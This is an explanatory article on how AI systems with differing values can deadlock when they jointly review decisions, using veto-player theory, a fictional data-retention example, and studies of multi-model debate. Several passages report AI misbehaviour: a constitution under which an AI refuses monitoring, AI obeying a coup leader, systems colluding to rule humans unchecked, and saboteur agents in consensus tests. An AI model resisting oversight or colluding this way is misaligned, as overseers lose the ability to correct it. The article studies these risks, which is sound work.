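# Deadlock and tie-breaking when AI systems with different values disagree

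## What is a deadlock between AI systems?

A deadlock between AI systems arises when several systems share a decision, disagree about it, and the rule for combining their judgements yields no decision or leaves everything as it was, although at least one of them favours a change. The problem arises in proposals for governing advanced AI that would have several systems with different priorities check one another, so that no ruler, company or machine decides important matters alone. These checks are useful only if the systems can block actions, and they will sometimes block actions that ought to go ahead. Someone or something may then have to break the deadlock, and that role carries power of its own.

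### Obedient AI and AI that refuses

An AI system that carries out every order would be useful to an owner who wants to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, explains that even dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose ability to refuse keeps power spread through society. AI systems that could replace these people and were loyal to one person would end that dependence.

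Refusals to follow orders have mattered in the past. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, an essay on how AI systems should behave, describes the 1991 Soviet coup, whose leaders ordered a special forces unit to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused and the coup collapsed. A perfectly obedient AI system would have carried out the order. Requiring AI systems to obey the law only partly solves this problem. In one of the essay's scenarios, a general tells an AI system to build a regiment that is loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. The system itself obeys the law, but nothing in its training forbids it to create other systems that don't, so it complies.

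The natural reply is to build AI that refuses bad orders. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* argues for this using the example of an employee whose boss wants the accounts falsified. ("Corrigibility" is an AI system's readiness to let people correct or redirect it.) The employee who refuses is more faithful to the organisation than the boss is. Likewise, the paper argues, an AI system should stay faithful to the values it was built to serve when the person giving the orders is abusing those values. This works as long as the system judges correctly who is abusing them, but a system with bad judgement could mistake the people trying to correct it for the abusers.

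*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) illustrates the worry with two "constitutions", written statements of values for use in training. One describes a virtuous agent and the other a subordinate. When the question was whether the AI would accept monitoring, the answer under the first constitution was to refuse, on the ground that outside control would compromise the system's own reasoned judgement. Under the second, the answer was to welcome supervision. These answers show what each constitution would teach a model, but not how a finished system would behave if it had real power. Still, good initial values are a weak safeguard when an AI holds power and nobody can correct or remove it.

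*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist, uses the term "AI dictatorship" for both dangers. The term can mean rule by a company, a government or the AI itself, and in each case the problem is unchecked power. The essay's cautionary example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and the abolition of torture, but no institution held his successors to those views. Its model is the Roman Republic as the Greek historian Polybius described it, where consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each check the others. The essay proposes outside checks on AI companies, such as a board that could delay a model's release by 90 days. Applying the Roman arrangement to the AI systems themselves would go beyond that proposal.

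### The proposal: several systems in place of one

That step is at least a few years old. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book predicting that a variety of AI systems would reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. More recently, *A Thousand AI Constitutions* argues that each leading AI company should write many constitutions for its models, with different values, instead of the usual one. This is partly to spread risk and partly to avoid locking in one morality for good. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a mathematical argument, published in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, that any AI with general intelligence will inevitably behave in ways its makers did not plan for. This would make perfect alignment (making an AI reliably pursue the goals people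 intend) impossible, so the researchers propose an ecosystem of AI systems with different goals and values. *Two AI futures to choose from* makes a political argument for variety, that fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history while fear of a runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. Forethought's coup report recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

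Variety alone checks nobody. A thousand different AI systems, each going about its own business, leave every one of them as free as before. For a check, some rule has to give several systems a say over the same decision, and in its strictest form the rule is that no significant action goes ahead until several independently built systems have approved it. This strict form is the one most prone to deadlock. (Others use the phrase "checks and balances" for something broader. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, divide power among people, the state, enterprises and AI, with AI as one actor of the four.)

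Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, formalize the idea of mutual checking. They count an agent as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A decision process has "k-oversight" if every harmful outcome that can occur has at least k responsible agents. With two-oversight, one rogue agent cannot cause harm unless another agent also passes up a chance to stop it. Guarding against k rogue agents acting together takes (k+1)-oversight.

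In one example, six factories share three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of two lakes, each lake borders four factories, and the fish in a lake die only if all four dump there. Three AI agents control the factories, which act in order: the first agent decides for factories 1 and 4, the second for 2 and 5, and the third for 3 and 6. After the first three factories have dumped, either every lake has one load and none can reach four, or one lake has two loads. In the second case, exactly two of the remaining factories border that lake, and different agents control them. Either agent can save the fish by dumping elsewhere, so if the fish die, each of the two could have prevented it.

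Mohsen and Naumov also prove that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. In the factory case, two agents are enough, one controlling the first three factories and the other controlling the last three. So by this measure, adding a third agent gives a designer no extra protection against a single rogue agent.

However, the model leaves out the difficulty that matters most here, which is that AI systems with different values may disagree about which outcomes are harmful. The model fixes the harmful outcomes in advance, and everybody would agree that dead fish are a bad result.

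Two objections deny that the systems would check one another at all. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a thousand AI systems are no help if they all pursue strange ends and none wants people to flourish. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* takes the other objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: powerful systems with different goals might cooperate so well that they act as one. They could respect checks and balances among themselves and still govern humans unchecked. Song's *The Many Kings Problem* predicts the reverse, that advanced AI systems will never agree on who has final authority and that humans will survive because the systems cannot agree to get rid of them. Song concedes that companies could undo this by merging models or training one to copy another, which might cost far less than defeating a rival.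 These are all forecasts about systems that do not exist yet. It is more certain that deadlock is a problem only for systems that differ and act on their differences, and that systems that never disagree are not much of a check.

### An example: three reviewers and a 30-day rule

In a fictional country, the police may keep phone-location data for 30 days. Changing that period requires approval from three AI reviewers, A, B and C. Each has a different *value profile*, the set of priorities an AI system uses to judge what should be done. Reviewer A gives the most weight to privacy, C gives the most weight to solving crimes, and B's priorities fall between theirs.

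A reviewer's *ideal point* is the outcome it likes best. A's is 10 days, B's is 40 and C's is 60. A reviewer likes a period less the further it is from the reviewer's ideal point, so B likes 35 days as much as 45. A real retention law would also cover things like who may search the data and with what warrant, and real preferences would be more complicated, but one scale is enough for most of what follows.

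Each reviewer is a *veto player*, an actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The term comes from political science, which has a theory of how veto players make policy harder to change. The *default* is what happens if the reviewers reach no agreement, and here it is the status quo of 30 days. A legislature could instead require the police to delete all the data if a review ends without agreement, and C would then have much more to lose from a failed review.

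### Disagreement about facts, values and authority

The reviewers may disagree about *facts*. Suppose A estimates that almost no investigation uses data more than 30 days old, and C estimates that a fifth of them do. Someone can check the case files and count. The files may be incomplete and the count may take a year, but A and C can each specify in advance what finding would show its estimate to be wrong.

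They may also disagree about *values*. Suppose all three now accept the same count and agree that keeping data for 60 days would solve 200 more burglaries a year. A can still hold that solving 200 more burglaries does not justify keeping records of everyone's movements for another month, and C can hold that it does. They disagree about how much privacy is worth giving up to solve more crimes, and more case files would not settle that.

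Evidence sometimes settles a dispute that seems to be about values. A might oppose long storage mainly because it expects the data to leak, and a good security audit could then raise A's ideal point. A dispute is about values if it would persist even when the reviewers shared every relevant fact. This test may be harder to apply to AI systems. Song argues that systems with different designs and training histories will differ even about what counts as evidence. If so, they could look at the same files and never agree. Song leaves open whether today's systems differ that deeply.

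The third kind of disagreement is about whose instructions count. For example, parliament might set the 30-day rule, and the interior minister, citing an emergency, might order the reviewers to approve 60 days. Two reviewers could agree on every fact and on the value of privacy but still disagree about what to do, because one defers to parliament and the other to the minister.

AI companies already deal with a simpler version of this problem. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction to its models, and each policy in the company's rulebook for them, has an authority level, and that the higher level takes precedence. A user can't override the safety rule against helping with a bomb, but can generally get the model to mock him, because the policy against abuse ranks below his request. This method works because OpenAI has fixed the ranking beforehand, but it can't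 resolve a dispute over the ranking itself. Forethought imagines such a dispute in its essay on AI character. In the middle of a constitutional crisis, a country's leader gives a command of doubtful legality, and parts of the government take opposite sides over it. By then, AI systems run communications, policing and the army's logistics. Uncertainty about which side the systems will obey is itself destabilising.

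Evidence settles part of such a dispute, such as whether the minister really signed the order or what the emergency law says. Song argues persuasively that the remaining questions, who may suspend the ordinary rules and whose reading of them prevails, depend on prior commitments about authority that data cannot supply. Cleverer systems will mostly just argue more skillfully for their own side.

### Ties, blocked proposals and endless discussion

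A *deadlock* is a state in which the decision rule produces no decision, or only the default, even though some participants want a change. Programmers use the word more narrowly, for processes that each wait for another to release something. If all three reviewers were content with 30 days, keeping it would not be a deadlock. The definition covers three situations that call for different remedies.

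A vote is tied when the systems have voted but the voting rule does not produce a winner. Three reviewers who all answer a yes-or-no question cannot tie under majority rule, but they can tie when choosing a period, for example if 10, 40 and 60 days get one vote each. Breaking a tie requires only a way to choose among options that already have equal support.

A blocked proposal still has a clear outcome under the rule. If two reviewers approve a new period and the third refuses, the period stays at 30 days because all three must agree. Whoever designed the veto may be satisfied with that result. A tie-breaking method would not help because there is no tie. The period can change only if someone alters the proposal, persuades the third reviewer or removes its veto.

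Sometimes the systems never reach a result. They keep exchanging arguments or amending the proposal in circles, and no rule requires them to stop. They lack *liveness*, the computer science term for the property that a group of systems eventually reaches some decision. Mohsen and Naumov's general model covers this case because it allows a decision process to loop. By their definition, a strategy that keeps the process looping forever avoids harm, since the process never reaches a harmful outcome. That is reasonable if the only aim is to prevent harm. It is less satisfactory for the police, who keep working under the 30-day rule although nobody has decided to retain it. A deadline would end the discussion, but the vote that follows may still produce a tie or a veto.

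An *arbiter* is the person, system or procedure that decides when the AI systems cannot agree. It might be a judge, another AI system or a coin toss. An arbiter breaks a tie by choosing between options that already have support, but to overcome a veto it must overrule a reviewer whose refusal was meant to block the decision. If it can do that whenever it likes, the arbiter controls the outcome.

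## Do more checks mean more gridlock?

An extra reviewer causes more gridlock only if it objects to changes that the existing reviewers would all have accepted. Ten reviewers with similar values may block no more changes than two would, and a single newcomer with unusual values can block changes that everyone else wants. This follows from veto-player theory, which the political scientist George Tsebelis developed in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) to compare how easily very different governments can change policy. He predicted that change gets harder as veto players become more numerous, as their positions move further apart, and as each one becomes more united internally.

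### Winsets and the gridlock interval

The reviewers can replace a default only with an outcome that all of them prefer to it. These outcomes form the *winset*. If the winset is empty, the default stays.

The current rule requires police to delete phone-location data after 30 days. Reviewer A (ideal point 10 days) prefers any shorter period, B (40) prefers anything between 30 and 50 days, and C (60) prefers anything between 30 and 90. All three don't prefer any one period to the current 30 days, so the winset is empty and the rule stays in place, even though 30 days is no reviewer's ideal.

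The winset depends on the default. If the default is 80 days, C would accept anything between 40 and 80, and so would A and B, so the winset runs from 40 to 80. A veto player whose preferred period is close to the default allows only small changes. If the default is 5 days, for example, A would accept nothing above 15, so the winset runs only from 5 to 15, although B and C would prefer much longer periods.

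No period from 10 to 60 days can be changed, because A vetoes any increase and C vetoes any decrease. This range is the *gridlock interval*. Outside it, all three reviewers want to move in the same direction, and the result depends heavily on who writes the proposal. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, considers a veto player that can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the period starts at 80 days and A can make such an offer, it would propose a little over 40, the shortest period C will accept. C would propose its own ideal of 60, so the choice of proposer changes the result by almost 20 days.

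Gridlock isn't bad in itself. Tsebelis points out that people who like the status quo will like rules that protect it, and he is surprised by how often people forget this. For example, a privacy campaigner who fears a 60-day rule should be glad that A has a veto.

### Extra reviewers that block nothing further

Suppose the legislature adds reviewer D, with an ideal point of 25 days, and reviewer E, with an ideal point of 50. All five must now approve a change. The gridlock interval is still 10 to 60.

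Suppose a proposal would replace the default of 70 days with 50. Reviewers whose ideal point is below the midpoint, 60, prefer the proposal. The midpoint between any default and proposal separates the reviewers who prefer one from those who prefer the other. If A and C are both on the proposal's side of the midpoint, so is everyone between them, including D and E. D and E can therefore never object to a proposal that A and C both accept. Tsebelis calls such veto players *absorbed*.

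If reviewer F joins with an ideal point of 90, the gridlock interval becomes 10 to 90. The reviewers could previously have agreed to shorten an 80-day period, but F would rather lengthen it, so it can no longer be changed. Adding a hundred reviewers with ideal points between 10 and 60 would not have widened the interval at all. Giving AI models many different constitutions, as proposed, could therefore lead to very little gridlock or a lot of it, depending on how far apart the most extreme models are.

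Absorption is less common when a decision has several parts. Suppose the reviewers must also decide how strict the rules for police warrants should be. A and C would both accept a routine warrant, but B wants a senior judge to approve every search. B is in the middle on storage but at an extreme on warrants, so it can block packages that A and C like. The midpoint argument still works, but being "between" the others now means being inside the shape formed by their ideal points, and B is outside it. The more separate questions a decision raises, the more likely a reviewer is to be extreme on at least one.

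An absorbed reviewer can still be useful as a backup. If someone tampers with C so that it approves everything, E becomes the outermost reviewer on that side, and the interval shrinks to 10–50 instead of 10–40. This is a reason to include reviewers that would be redundant if all the others worked properly.

### Requiring fewer than all the votes

A designer can also keep all five reviewers and let a change pass with fewer approvals. If a change needs votes from q of n reviewers, where q is more than half of n, the gridlock interval runs from the (n−q+1)th lowest ideal point to the qth lowest.

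The formula comes from counting the votes in each direction. Lengthening the period takes q reviewers whose ideal points are above the current period, so the (n−q+1)th ideal point must be above it. Shortening it takes q reviewers whose ideal points are below the current period, so the qth must be below it. If the current period is between those two points, neither change has enough votes. For reviewers at 10, 25, 40, 50 and 60 days, the results are as follows.

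| Approvals needed | Gridlock interval | What happens to the 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 10 to 60 days | It stays |
| 4 of 5 | 25 to 50 days | It stays, because only three reviewers want a longer period |
| 3 of 5 | 40 days only | Three reviewers can replace it with any period between 30 and 50 days |

Requiring four votes instead of five would let voters change a 55-day rule but not the 30-day one. A *qualified majority* (a required vote share above one half) helps break gridlock only when the default is far enough from the middle.

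The same formula applies to the US Senate, where ending a filibuster (holding up a bill by refusing to let debate close) takes 60 of 100 votes. With n = 100 and q = 60, the interval runs from the 41st senator to the 60th. *Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2025) treats these two senators as the chamber's effective veto players.

A voting rule can require more agreement in practice than its vote count suggests, though. Tsebelis describes a parliament in which any three of five equal parties could pass a law, but the same three always govern together, so each of them has a veto. If A, B and D formed such a bloc among the reviewers, perhaps because one company built them all, a three-vote rule would have a gridlock interval of 10–40, and the 30-day rule would be stuck again. Absences have a similar effect. The European Parliament needs an absolute majority of all its members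 for some amendments, so when nearly half of them are away, everyone present must agree. If D and E were offline, a three-vote rule would require A, B and C all to agree.

### Objections that come at random

The discussion so far assumes that reviewers object because of their values, but they may also object by mistake. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good proposals, independently of the others. If approval must be unanimous, a good proposal has an 86% chance (0.95³) of passing three reviewers and a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing ten. With errors like these, every added reviewer increases gridlock, whatever its values.

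The spatial model (with ideal points on a line) fits AI systems that understand a proposal the same way but weigh its effects differently. The random model fits systems that misread documents or give different answers to the same question. It is also a fair approximation for a panel of specialists, where one checks for security holes and another for legal problems, if the two kinds of fault occur mostly independently. It fits badly when the reviewers are copies of one AI system, because copies tend to make the same mistakes, and ten of them may reject hardly more proposals than one would.

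A real panel would probably show both effects. D and E don't widen the gridlock interval, but if every reviewer mistakenly blocks a generally welcome change 5% of the time, adding them lowers the chance that such a change passes from 86% with three reviewers to 77% with five.

The remedies also differ. Resubmitting the same text can overcome an accidental objection. With ten reviewers who make fresh, independent errors each time, allowing a second attempt raises the chance of approval from 60% to 84%, but it also gives a bad proposal a second chance to pass. Resubmission won't overcome A's veto of a 60-day rule, because A will veto it every time. Requiring fewer votes would let a panel ignore a stray objection, but would lead to other kinds of error. Before changing the rule, it would be worth resubmitting some rejected proposals unchanged to see how many objections recur.

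### What happened in parliaments

Political scientists have tested the spatial model by counting laws. *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis, 1999) examined laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Coalitions whose parties were further apart ideologically produced fewer significant laws. Governments that lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors produced more significant laws.

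That study rested on only 75 significant laws. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) used about 5,600 reforms from 13 countries over some twenty years. It found no effect of ideological distance for governments in general, but did find one for coalitions that had a majority and would lose it if any party left. Among these, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year when the parties were closest to about 14 when they were furthest apart.

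This weakens the theory as a general account of governments but gives fairly good support to its central mechanism. A coalition with votes to spare can ignore one of its parties, and a minority government needs help from the opposition, so in both cases the list of governing parties is a poor guide to who holds a veto. The three AI reviewers resemble the coalitions in which the effect appeared, because the law gives each reviewer a veto that nobody can bypass. That would no longer be true if the police could get an extension from some other body. Angelova and colleagues also found that governments introduced about a quarter more reforms in recession years, so the amount of change depends on how badly people want it as well as on who can stop it.

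The European Union is an example of loosening a veto. For years, an understanding between governments had made unanimity the norm in the Council of Ministers, where national governments vote on laws. During that time the European Court of Justice, rather than the Council, pushed integration forward. The Single European Act of 1987 brought in qualified majority voting. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and according to Tsebelis, Europe completed its single market within five years. The timing fits the theory well, but the governments also wanted a single market when they changed the voting rule, so some of those laws might have passed anyway.

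The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the United States. In his 1991 book *Divided We Govern*, David Mayhew compared periods of one-party control with periods of divided government, when one party holds the presidency and the other controls at least part of Congress. According to Edwards, Barrett and Peake's summary, about the same amount of important legislation passed in both. Fewer major laws would be expected under divided government, because the veto players should be further apart.

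Tsebelis replies that one party rarely has full control in Washington. Because of the filibuster, an important bill needs 60 Senate votes, and the governing party almost never has 60 seats. The minority party can therefore block the bill even when it has lost the presidency and both chambers. A president of either party is also unlikely to veto a bill with enough support from both parties to pass the Senate. On this account, Mayhew found little difference because he was comparing one kind of divided government with another.

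Jones (2001), in *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock*, tested a version of this reply on 230 major proposals considered from 1975 onward. After accounting for how sharply the parties disagreed on each proposal and how many seats they held, he found that divided government made no difference to whether proposals failed. Sharper disagreement made failure more likely, but less so when one party was close to having the seats to defeat filibusters and vetoes. The gridlock formula would suggest this result, since gridlock in the formula depends on distance and the required number of votes.

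Mayhew's finding is disputed. A reanalysis of his data, *Divided government and the legislative productivity of congress, 1945-94*, concludes that divided government does reduce landmark legislation and that Mayhew missed this because he combined series of laws that behave differently over time. Ansolabehere, Palmer and Schneer, using a database that goes back to 1789, find that one-party control is associated with about four more significant acts per two-year Congress in the twentieth century, but only one more in the nineteenth.

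Removing the filibuster might reduce gridlock less than its critics expect. Curry and Lee (2022), in *One Obstacle among Many*, followed 284 priorities of congressional majority parties from 1985 to 2020. The parties failed completely on 43% of them under one-party control and on 51% under divided government, a difference that could be chance. But majorities got most of what they wanted on 35% of their priorities under one-party control and on only 15% under divided government, where compromises were more common. A count of laws passed would miss that difference. The filibuster was a significant cause of failure, but disagreement inside the majority party was a more common one. An AI reviewer made up of several models could also stall because of internal disagreement before it cast its vote.

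### Better proposals and lazier reviewers

A veto can also change what people propose. Hirsch and Shotts model a contest in which drafters choose a policy's position and invest in its quality. Quality means anything all participants value, such as lower costs or competent administration. Each participant's satisfaction is the policy's quality minus the square of its distance from that participant's ideal position.

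In the retention example, quality might consist of encryption, a record of every search and reliable deletion. At 30 days, A is 20 days from its ideal point and loses 20², or 400 units. At 40 days, the loss is 30², or 900. A drafter who wants 40 days must add at least 500 units of quality to win A's consent, and one who wants 60 days must add 2,100. Everyone benefits from the encryption and the records, including B, who might have accepted 40 days without them.

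Whether B gains overall depends on how extreme the veto players are. In the model, two drafters on opposite sides compete to please a decision-maker in the centre. Very moderate veto players hurt the decision-maker because they limit how far either drafter can move policy, which weakens the competition. Very extreme ones demand such high quality that nobody drafts anything, and gridlock follows. Between these extremes, vetoes can help if the status quo is well away from the centre, because one drafter then dislikes the status quo enough to do the hard work that the opposing veto player demands.

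The effort of drafting affects where gridlock begins. Suppose the two drafters are equally far from the centre, at distance x, and each unit of quality reduces a drafter's satisfaction by α units, with α greater than 2. A status quo exactly at the centre becomes stuck once the veto players' distance from it reaches x/(α−1). With α = 3 this is half the drafters' distance, and with α = 2.5 it is two thirds. AI systems that can rewrite a proposal with little effort might therefore tolerate more extreme reviewers before gridlock begins. But this result depends on the assumption that enough quality will win over any veto player. Better drafting will not help if A thinks storing innocent people's movements for a long time is wrong however good the encryption is.

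Adding reviewers may also make each one less careful. In Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?*, a former head of a university department recalls documents that still had glaring errors after a series of reviews, because each reviewer assumed that another would read them properly. The essay argues that, for the same reason, legislatures with several veto points will sometimes produce worse laws than a single responsible body would.

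For example, one careful reviewer who catches 90% of serious faults does better than three careless ones who each catch half, because the three together miss 12.5% even if their errors are independent. The essay offers an argument and an anecdote, and its author says that the problem did not arise often. It is unclear whether AI reviewers would slack off like this. A designer could remove the most obvious temptation by having each system review the proposal separately, without telling it that others will check too. If reviewers did become careless, the panel would deadlock less often but be a worse safeguard, so a high approval rate does not prove that the checks are working.

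### Six AI reviewers and six proposals

In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), of the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, report a direct experiment on AI systems. They gave the same six proposals to the same six reviewers and changed only the rule for combining the reviewers' judgements.

The proposals were designs for Byzantine consensus, a way for a network of computers to reach agreement even if some of them malfunction or send false information. All six met four hard requirements. They had to work as long as fewer than a third of the computers were faulty, use a number of messages that grows no faster than the square of the number of computers, come with complete proofs of safety and liveness, and be explained in at most 500 words.

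Three reviewers ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Explorer" looked for novelty, "Validator" for correct proofs and "Minimalist" for simplicity. The other three ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. "Robustifier" looked for resistance to attack, "Proofsmith" for sound proof methods and "Economizer" for efficiency. Each reviewer filled in a questionnaire that produced a score between 0 and 1, recommended acceptance or a veto, and listed any specific technical objections.

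Under unanimity, the panel accepted none of the six proposals because each drew at least one veto. The vetoes followed the reviewers' assigned roles. Reviewers concerned with proofs objected to the efficient designs, reviewers concerned with efficiency objected to the designs with the clearest proofs, and novel mechanisms drew complaints about complexity. When the researchers averaged each proposal's six scores and accepted any average of at least 0.6, all six proposals passed, because high scores from other reviewers could offset a low one.

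After the deadlock, the researchers asked the models to design a rule. The rule first eliminated any proposal if another scored at least as high with every reviewer and higher with at least one. It then eliminated any proposal that a reviewer had scored too far below its favourite. The remaining proposals went through a limited number of rounds in which the required support gradually fell. Vague dislike did not count as an objection, but a concrete technical objection blocked acceptance until the reviewer withdrew it or acknowledged an answer to it. Two proposals passed under this rule. The models then suggested looser settings, which five of the six approved, and three proposals passed under the revised rule.

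| Rule | Proposals accepted, of six |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0 |
| The models' own rule, first version | 2 |
| The models' own rule, revised version | 3 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 |

The experiment shows that capable models can deadlock over proposals that all meet the stated requirements, and that changing the rule can take the same panel from rejecting every proposal to accepting every one. It cannot show how often this would happen, because the researchers ran each rule only once, on proposals they had selected to provoke disagreement. Even if each reviewer independently had an 80% chance of approving each proposal, a unanimity rule would reject all six proposals in about one run out of six.

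The disagreement was also largely built in, because the researchers told one model to care about simplicity and another to care about proofs, and each did. Such specialists are almost by definition extreme on their own criterion, so few of them are absorbed. Models with different values but the same instructions might disagree much less, or disagree about other things. The number of accepted proposals also does not measure the quality of the decisions, because de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz had no independent standard for which designs deserved to pass. The averaging rule may have saved six good designs that overly strict reviewers would have blocked, or it may have let through a flaw that only one reviewer had noticed.

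## Can the systems argue or bargain their way to agreement?

AI systems with different values can often argue or bargain their way to agreement, but an agreement reached by argument may only show which system gave way more easily. Bargaining can settle some disputes that argument leaves open, because a system may accept a measure it dislikes in return for one it wants. Neither method helps when a system treats the point in dispute as non-negotiable.

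### How often models disagree

Models give the same answer to many moral questions without conferring. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. With their reasoning modes off or at the lowest setting, all five gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 79 scenarios. Some of these were textbook cases, such as diverting a runaway trolley, so the models may have learned the usual answer. The 21 disputed scenarios included torture to find a ticking bomb, autonomous weapons and predictive policing.

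Five models make ten pairs, and on the disputed scenarios an average of 5.4 pairs agreed. (A 4–1 split leaves six pairs in agreement and a 3–2 split leaves four.) When Madur turned reasoning on, the average rose to 6.7. Agreement increased on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. This is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because Madur made about twenty comparisons and the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for that many. Some increase was also likely by chance, because Madur had selected these scenarios for their disagreement. Reasoning also produced a dissenter on four of the 79 scenarios where the models had been unanimous. The reasoning was often brief, with Claude using an average of 33 tokens (word fragments) per answer and Qwen using 2,639. Longer reasoning might increase agreement further or produce more dissenters.

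How often models disagree depends heavily on the questions. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote 300,000 requests that each forced a choice between two respectable values. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. At least two of the twelve models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so some disagreement is likely, but most of the models diverged on more than 70,000 requests. Even the five OpenAI models, which share one published rulebook, disagreed strongly on over 26,000. Choosing a retention period involves the same kind of trade-off, so reviewers A, B and C will probably disagree regularly.

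### What happens when models debate

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models argue about 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the posts that had most divided human readers. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated in pairs. All three date from early 2025 or before, and none is a reasoning model. Each model chose one of five verdicts (the poster was at fault, the other side was, both were, neither was, or more information was needed) and explained it. If the verdicts differed, each model read the other's answer and both answered again at the same time, for up to four rounds. The instructions told them to find the correct verdict and not to change their minds just to reach agreement.

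The pairs agreed immediately on roughly half to two thirds of the dilemmas and resolved most of the rest through debate. They still disagreed on between 9.4% and 17.4% after the fourth round.

| Pair | Still in dispute after four rounds | How often each model changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 9.4% | GPT-4.1 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
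| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini. The two models initially disagreed but then reached agreement in 290 debates, so at least 284 of those ended with GPT-4.1's first verdict. This could be because GPT-4.1 had better arguments or just because it rarely changed its verdict. It affected the outcomes a lot, because GPT-4.1 initially cleared the poster in about four fifths of cases and Gemini in only about half.

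The values that the models cited also converged. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the two models' stated values grew by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% in debates that never reached agreement. This pattern could result from persuasion, or from one model giving in first and then adopting its opponent's reasons.

In another version the models spoke in turn, so the later speaker had read the earlier one's verdict. Almost 90% of debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 ended in the first round when Claude went first, compared with only about 40% when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 had rarely changed its verdict when both models answered at once, but in this version it was the most likely to adopt a verdict it had just read. Each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict by about nine and Gemini's by about five, but had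 almost no effect on Claude's. When all three models took turns, they agreed on almost every dilemma.

Whoever sets the speaking order can therefore influence the verdict without making an argument. If reviewer A is stubborn and C is not, their discussion may end close to 10 days even if C has the better case. One precaution is to record each reviewer's verdict before the discussion, check afterward who changed theirs, and repeat the discussion with a different speaking order.

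When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told three models to value consensus as much as correctness, all of them changed their verdicts more often, but they didn't reach agreement more often. Telling each model to win the argument made agreement rarer. The researchers ran each debate only once, and newer models that reason before answering may behave differently.

A false agreement can be worse than an open deadlock, because nobody knows anything is left to settle. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 2,677 records of groups that reached decisions in a flawed way. In 1,053 of them, agents agreed because the others did or treated the consensus itself as evidence. In 153, the group seemed to agree although it had never resolved a genuine conflict.

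Discussion can also shift a group's values when its members start out with the same ones. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of a model discuss moral dilemmas for six rounds, and compared their ratings with those of the same model alone. All six models found directly harming one person to help others, such as pushing someone to his death to save five, more acceptable in groups, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Human groups show a similar shift. When the harm was indirect, as when flipping a switch kills one person and saves several, discussion made no significant difference. Keeping location data is more like the indirect cases, so the study is only a weak reason to expect the panel to drift towards C's view. Still, testing A, B and C one at a time would not reveal such a drift.

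### Groups that stall

Models can fail to agree even when they have no conflicting preferences. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random number between 0 and 50. All the agents had to agree on one of these starting numbers within 50 rounds, and none had a reason to prefer any particular number. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, small open models from April 2025.

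Without saboteurs, the groups succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs. The success rate was 15.8% with the smaller model and 67.4% with the larger one. In most failures, the agents kept exchanging proposals until time ran out. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Merely mentioning in the instructions that saboteurs might be present cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Actual saboteurs lowered the success rate further, mostly by preventing agreement and very rarely by steering the group to an invalid result.

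A few lines of ordinary code would solve this task, for example by having everyone adopt the first agent's number. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, increased agreement in a similar game with a classical method for networks that contain faulty computers. Before an agent saw the others' numbers, a program removed a few of the highest and lowest. With 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B and a varying number of saboteurs, agreement rose to about 100%. In a test of only ten runs without saboteurs, it rose from 60% to 100%. The saboteurs had orders to push towards the ends of the range, and the filter removes extreme numbers, so subtler saboteurs might get past it.

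The method works because the honest agents have no preference about which number is chosen. If a program applied it to reviewers who want 10, 40 and 60 days, and removed the lowest and highest numbers, only B's 40 would remain. This would end the deadlock by changing the decision rule so that A and C no longer had vetoes.
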